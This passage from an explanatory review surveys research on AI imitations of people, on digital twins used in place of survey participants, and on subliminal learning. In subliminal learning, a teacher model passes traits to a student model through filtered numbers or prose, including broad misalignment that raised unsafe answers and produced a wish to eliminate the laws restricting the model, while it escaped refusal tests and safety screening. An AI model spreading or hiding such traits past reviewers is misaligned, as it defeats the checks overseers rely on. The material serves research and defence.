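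The imitations used a small model with 7 billion parameters, so a stronger model might have fooled the friends too. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested imitations in live chats. Friends and colleagues of one of the researchers chatted for up to ten minutes with the researcher and an imitation, and picked the real person in 13 of 20 rounds. With so few rounds, the true rate could be from about 43% to 82%, so the imitation might have been almost perfect or fairly easy to spot. The researchers also gave everyone a topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, to discourage questions that only the real person could answer.

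Machines may now be among the best judges of who wrote a text. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, one at a time, with no list of candidates and no internet access. The conference had never published the reviews or the reviewers' names. Fable named the right reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 reviews. In other tests, models did well with writers who were familiar from their training data and very badly with unfamiliar ones.

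A model like this could check whether an imitator's work reads like the demonstrator's, though the researchers did not test it on imitations. The model might rely mainly on a person's favourite topics and turns of phrase. An imitator could copy those perfectly and still approve a request the person would have refused.

Most of these experiments used prompted models, but further training can produce much better imitations. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), expert readers strongly preferred human writing to a prompted model's imitations of well-known writers. Their preference reversed after researchers trained the model on those writers' books. Liking a text is different from failing to recognise it as an imitation, but the result suggests that tests of prompted models may overestimate how easily people would notice a trained imitator.

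### Models in place of survey participants

Judges in a Turing test base their decisions on only a few conversations. Researchers who use models in place of survey participants can compare hundreds of the models' answers with those of real people, which reveals differences that no single answer would show.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested "digital twins", language models meant to answer as a particular person would. Each twin had its human's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, finances, reasoning and other matters. The researchers ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of these people, gave the twins the same questions, and compared the answers on 164 measures.

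They scored accuracy from 0 to 1. On a seven-point scale, a twin that answered 6 when its human answered 5 would score 0.83. They also calculated the correlation between twins and humans, which shows whether the twins of people who gave high answers also gave high answers.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with answers chosen at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |
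| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 facts such as age, income and religion | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The model's accuracy was 0.748, but it scored almost as well when given no information about the person. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those the model gave without personal information than to those of the person it imitated. Other models, and a version of GPT-4.1 with extra training on the earlier answers, did no better overall.

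The twins' answers also varied less than the human answers on 154 of the 164 measures. Suppose both sets of answers follow bell curves with the same average, but the twins' answers have only 70% of the spread. If 2.3% of people answered above some high value, only about 0.2% of twins would. Each twin's answer would look normal, but most of the unusual answers would be missing. An overseer's rare objection is an unusual answer, so a copy of the overseer that varies too little could be dangerous even if everything it says is reasonable.

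The averages differed too, by 0.35 standard deviations on a typical measure. If both sets of answers follow bell curves with the same spread, someone who sees a single answer can correctly guess whether it came from a person or a twin at most 57% of the time. But with 200 answers from each, a gap that size would appear by chance less than once in 2,000 times. A reviewer who read the answers one by one would probably miss a difference that is obvious in a comparison with human data.

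Some of the differences had a consistent direction. Twins were more likely than their humans to answer that people are fair and can be trusted. Their answers also showed more acceptance of algorithms in hiring and less concern about targeted advertising. They tended to give the right answer to factual questions that their humans got wrong. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views, so a trusted person with unusual opinions might be especially hard to copy.

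Testing the twins only on well-known experiments would have hidden some of these faults. People tend to stay with an option already selected for them. The twins showed this tendency strongly in a classic experiment but not in a new one, probably because the model's training data described the classic one.

Digital twins can match the human average without accurately copying individuals. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) compared twins with people on several standard psychology experiments. One measured how much people's choices change when the same options are described as gains or as losses. The average effect was fairly close, at 0.76 standard deviations in people and 0.94 in twins, but the correlation between each twin and its human was only 0.003 after adjusting for other factors. Another experiment had the highest such correlation, 0.26, but the overall effect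 went in opposite directions for twins and people. A developer who checked only the averages, or only the individual matches, would have missed one of these failures.

### Noticing a difference and noticing harm

None of these experiments measured whether the differences that people missed were harmful. Most of the clues that revealed the machines concerned style, which is weak evidence about safety. A harmless imitator might use the word "crucial" too often, and a program with a hidden backdoor might contain nothing that Pangram or an experienced reader would recognise as a machine's work. To measure harm, researchers would need to know what the demonstrator would have done in the same situation, as Peng and colleagues did, and then track what happened when people acted on the imitator's answer instead.

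The twins' answers about hiring algorithms show why the second step matters. Suppose a company wants to know whether its staff would accept software that screens job applicants, and puts the question to their digital twins. The twins' answers are more favourable than the staff's would be, so the company goes ahead. No single answer looks wrong, and the company would find the error only by asking the staff. How much harm the error does depends on how well the software treats the applicants, which the company can't learn from the twins' answers.

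## Traits passed on through training data that look harmless

A comparison with human answers is only as reliable as those answers. In imitative amplification, people write the examples with help from copies of the previous model, so each new model learns partly from machine-written text. Research on "subliminal learning" has found that one model can pass a trait to another through text that has nothing visibly wrong with it, so having reviewers read the examples and discard the bad ones may not be enough.

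### The original experiments

Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and *Nature* published a later version in April 2026. They gave one language model, the teacher, a trait such as a love of owls. The teacher then did an unrelated task, such as continuing a list of random numbers. The researchers removed anything that referred to the trait from the teacher's output and trained a second model, the student, to imitate the rest. The student started as a copy of the teacher from before it was given the trait.

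*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) recounts an experiment in which student models trained on numbers from an owl-loving teacher model chose owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. A filter had removed between 23% and 38% of the number data, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), and each student trained on 10,000 of the remaining examples.

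Control students learned from numbers written by a teacher without the trait. For Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, the researchers also used numbers from teachers that loved other animals. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría note in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) that those students almost never named the target animal, with one or two exceptions. Training on numbers in general therefore can't explain the result.

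The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step mathematical reasoning. Teachers trained to be broadly misaligned also passed on their misalignment through number sequences, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that traits did not pass from teacher to student when the two came from different original models. A Nature Asia press summary adds that the researchers considered traits such as favourite animals and trees simplistic, and did not know how more complex traits might pass between models.

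### Why a shared starting point matters

The effect is clearest in the smallest of the original experiments, which *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) repeated 100 times. The teacher and the student began as identical untrained networks with 13 outputs, ten for the digits 0 to 9 and three with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student trained only on images of random noise, learning to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs. It then recognised 55% of handwritten digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

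Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this. A simplified version goes as follows. Let d be the small change in parameters that turned the shared starting network into the teacher, and let J be the matrix that gives the effect of small parameter changes on the outputs the student has to copy. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If training minimises the squared difference, one small step changes the student's parameters by

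s = η JᵀJd,

where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

d · s = η |Jd|²,

which is never negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, unless the teacher's change had no effect at all on the outputs being copied. If d was a small step that improved the teacher's digit recognition, the student's step should improve its own slightly too. Nothing in the formula depends on what the outputs are about, so a filter that looks only at their meaning does not remove the effect. But if the two networks start from different parameters, the gap between them is mostly unrelated to what the teacher learned, and the argument fails.

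The theorem covers only one step near the shared starting point and, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses, does not guarantee the direction of later steps. Kitkana and Arora found that about 78% of the student's steps did point slightly towards better digit recognition. The average alignment was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet when they removed this component from each step, digit recognition fell to 10%, while the student matched the meaningless outputs as well as before. The whole effect had come from many very small contributions. Using this removal as a remedy would require knowing which trait to remove.

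*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) offers a more specific explanation for language models. An instruction to love cats shifts a model's internal activity in a roughly constant direction, known as a steering vector. The shift makes the model talk about cats, but also slightly changes which numbers it picks. Filtering removes the talk of cats but leaves the changed number choices. A student that started as the same model can reproduce those choices by learning a similar shift, which also makes it prefer cats. In a different model, the same choices need not correspond to the same shift.

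Blank and colleagues tested this by cancelling the shift in the teacher while it wrote the numbers, which removed nearly all of the effect. Undoing the learned shift in the student removed more than half of it. The theory also predicts fairly well which traits will transfer. Of 16 animals, four had steering vectors that never made the original model prefer them, and preferences for those four did not transfer at all. The researchers do not claim that steering vectors explain everything, and they mainly tested teachers that had received an instruction.

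### How far the effect extends

Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the effect in Qwen but found it weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in the French model Ministral. The strongest results were for politicians. After training on numbers from a teacher told to love Donald Trump, Qwen named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. The preference for elephants, dogs and tigers went down instead of up.

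The same researchers trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. Given one sequence of each kind, it would pick out the teacher's about 53% of the time. A stronger classifier might do better, but a person reading the sequences would be very unlikely to tell them apart.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, studied a trait more relevant to alignment. They instructed the teacher model to be evil but trained its students only on numbers. The table shows how often the students gave unsafe answers to 300 questions.

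| Number sequences from the "evil" teacher | Unsafe according to AI judges | Unsafe according to human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| 10,000 | 10.7% | 11.7% |
| 20,000 | 23.0% | 25.3% |
| 40,000 | 33.7% | 38.0% |

When asked for a wish, the control student answered with knowledge or an end to hunger, while the student trained on 40,000 examples answered with eliminating the laws that restricted it. Yet the students were about as likely as before to begin replies to harmful requests with a refusal, so testing only for refusals would not have revealed the change. Dong and colleagues also warn that a trial on a small part of the data may underestimate what a model will learn from all of it.

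Ordinary prose can carry a trait too. Gisler and colleagues had teacher models reword sentences without changing their meaning, and used AI judges to reject unfaithful versions. Student models trained by a teacher that preferred dolphins chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The difference was still 18 points when every sentence insulted dolphins. Only two of the five animals showed a strong effect, and people did not systematically check the rewording, so some subtle differences in meaning may remain. Still, the result suggests that reviewers can't rule out a hidden trait by checking what a text says. Balcells Obeso and colleagues likewise found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

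Researchers disagree about how much of this would happen in ordinary training. Most of the experiments on open models used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. The effect also depended on the standing instruction given to the student. Some students were trained with an instruction that called them ChatGPT. They named the wolf in 98% of their answers when tested with that instruction, but in no more than 1% when tested with Qwen's default instruction.

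*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) disputes part of this account. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with the smallest possible LoRA add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its parameters trained. But penalties that kept a student's parameters small or close to their starting values made the effect stronger, even with large add-ons. Feng and colleagues conclude that the cause is the restriction on how far the parameters can move, not LoRA itself. Training all the parameters can also pass on the trait, but takes far more data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) similarly found that training all of a student's parameters on numbers from a cat-loving teacher still made it draw cats more often than the original model did.

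"Artifact" therefore seems too strong a word for the effect, although it is clearly fragile. The finding about penalties is awkward for safety, because developers might otherwise keep a model close to its starting point as a precaution.

### Passing a trait through several rounds

Vo and colleagues ran the experiment closest to repeated rounds of amplification. They trained a teacher to prefer owls and had it write number sequences. A fresh copy of the original model learned from those numbers and wrote numbers for the next copy, and so on for ten generations. They repeated this with three separate teachers, all of which mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The average rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

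After the first generation, the rate fell by an average of about 10% of its value per round, whereas harmful answers in a tree of calls become more common. But a slowly fading trait can still build up if each round adds more of it. If every round kept 90% of the existing trait and added the same small amount, the total would level off at about ten times that amount.

When Vo and colleagues removed the model's default instruction, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but its internal activity was still shifted in the teachers' direction on every question. A developer who tested it only without the instruction would have concluded that the trait was gone.

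These figures probably do not represent a typical teacher. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers because a large share of their outputs passed the filter. In a fourth line, the teacher answered mostly in words, so the filter removed nearly everything and the trait died out.

### Examples written by people and examples written by models

In each round of amplification, the new model would probably start from the same pretrained model as the previous one, or from the previous one itself. Subliminal learning works best when models are related in this way. If one model acquired a bad trait through a copying error, its replies could pass the trait into the next model's training examples, even if the person using the replies and the reviewers found every one acceptable. Emulated researchers who learn from one another's papers would face the same risk.

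Log loss penalises even unrecognised harm when a trusted person writes the training examples, but it offers no protection when a model with a harmful trait writes them. Blank and colleagues found that adding a trait's steering vector to a model usually improved its predictions of text written by a copy with that trait. Training on such text therefore rewards the student model for acquiring the trait.

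It is uncertain how much of the trait would survive amplification, because a person writes the final answer. Any passages they copied from the model's replies would keep their wording, but rewriting everything would probably disturb many of the patterns that carry the trait. Gisler and colleagues tested the reverse, a model rewording text it had received. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) points out that demonstrations of the effect usually need tens of thousands of examples. People might never write that many answers, although each would be much longer than a list of numbers.

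The analogy fails for examples that people write alone. The theorem requires a shared starting point, and a person has no parameters in common with a language model. Someone's habits in choosing numbers or words also have no special connection to the directions in which a particular model's activity can shift. Traits therefore cannot pass through this channel in plain imitation of people, or in the first round of amplification, when the person has no model to consult. An imitator may still pick up a person's real traits from subtle clues in their writing, but these are the traits of a demonstrator the developer decided to trust.

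A model can pass on a trait through text that people wrote if it helps to choose the training examples. Feng and colleagues describe a method in which a model with a bias selects pairs of better and worse replies from an existing collection. One collection they used contains replies that people wrote on an internet forum. Student models trained on the selected pairs acquired the bias, although the biased model had written none of the replies. Developers often use models to filter training data, so human authorship alone is not enough to prevent traits from being passed on.

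Starting each round from a different kind of model would reduce the transfer of traits but not eliminate it. Dong and colleagues told a Qwen teacher that it was GPT and removed all model names from its outputs. After training on 100,000 examples, a Gemma student ranked GPT first among its possible identities. Feng and colleagues report in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) that traits can also cross between models when the teacher answers a broad range of ordinary questions. They add that people and AI judges can often find traces of the trait by reading such data.

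Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where training data come from and testing the model that wrote them. In amplification, that would mean examining the copies that people consult as well as the answers people write. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, propose checking how the data would change a model during training. They found that these changes correlate with the steering vector used to bias the teacher. This check might expose a trait that no reader could see, but an auditor would first need some idea of which trait to look for.
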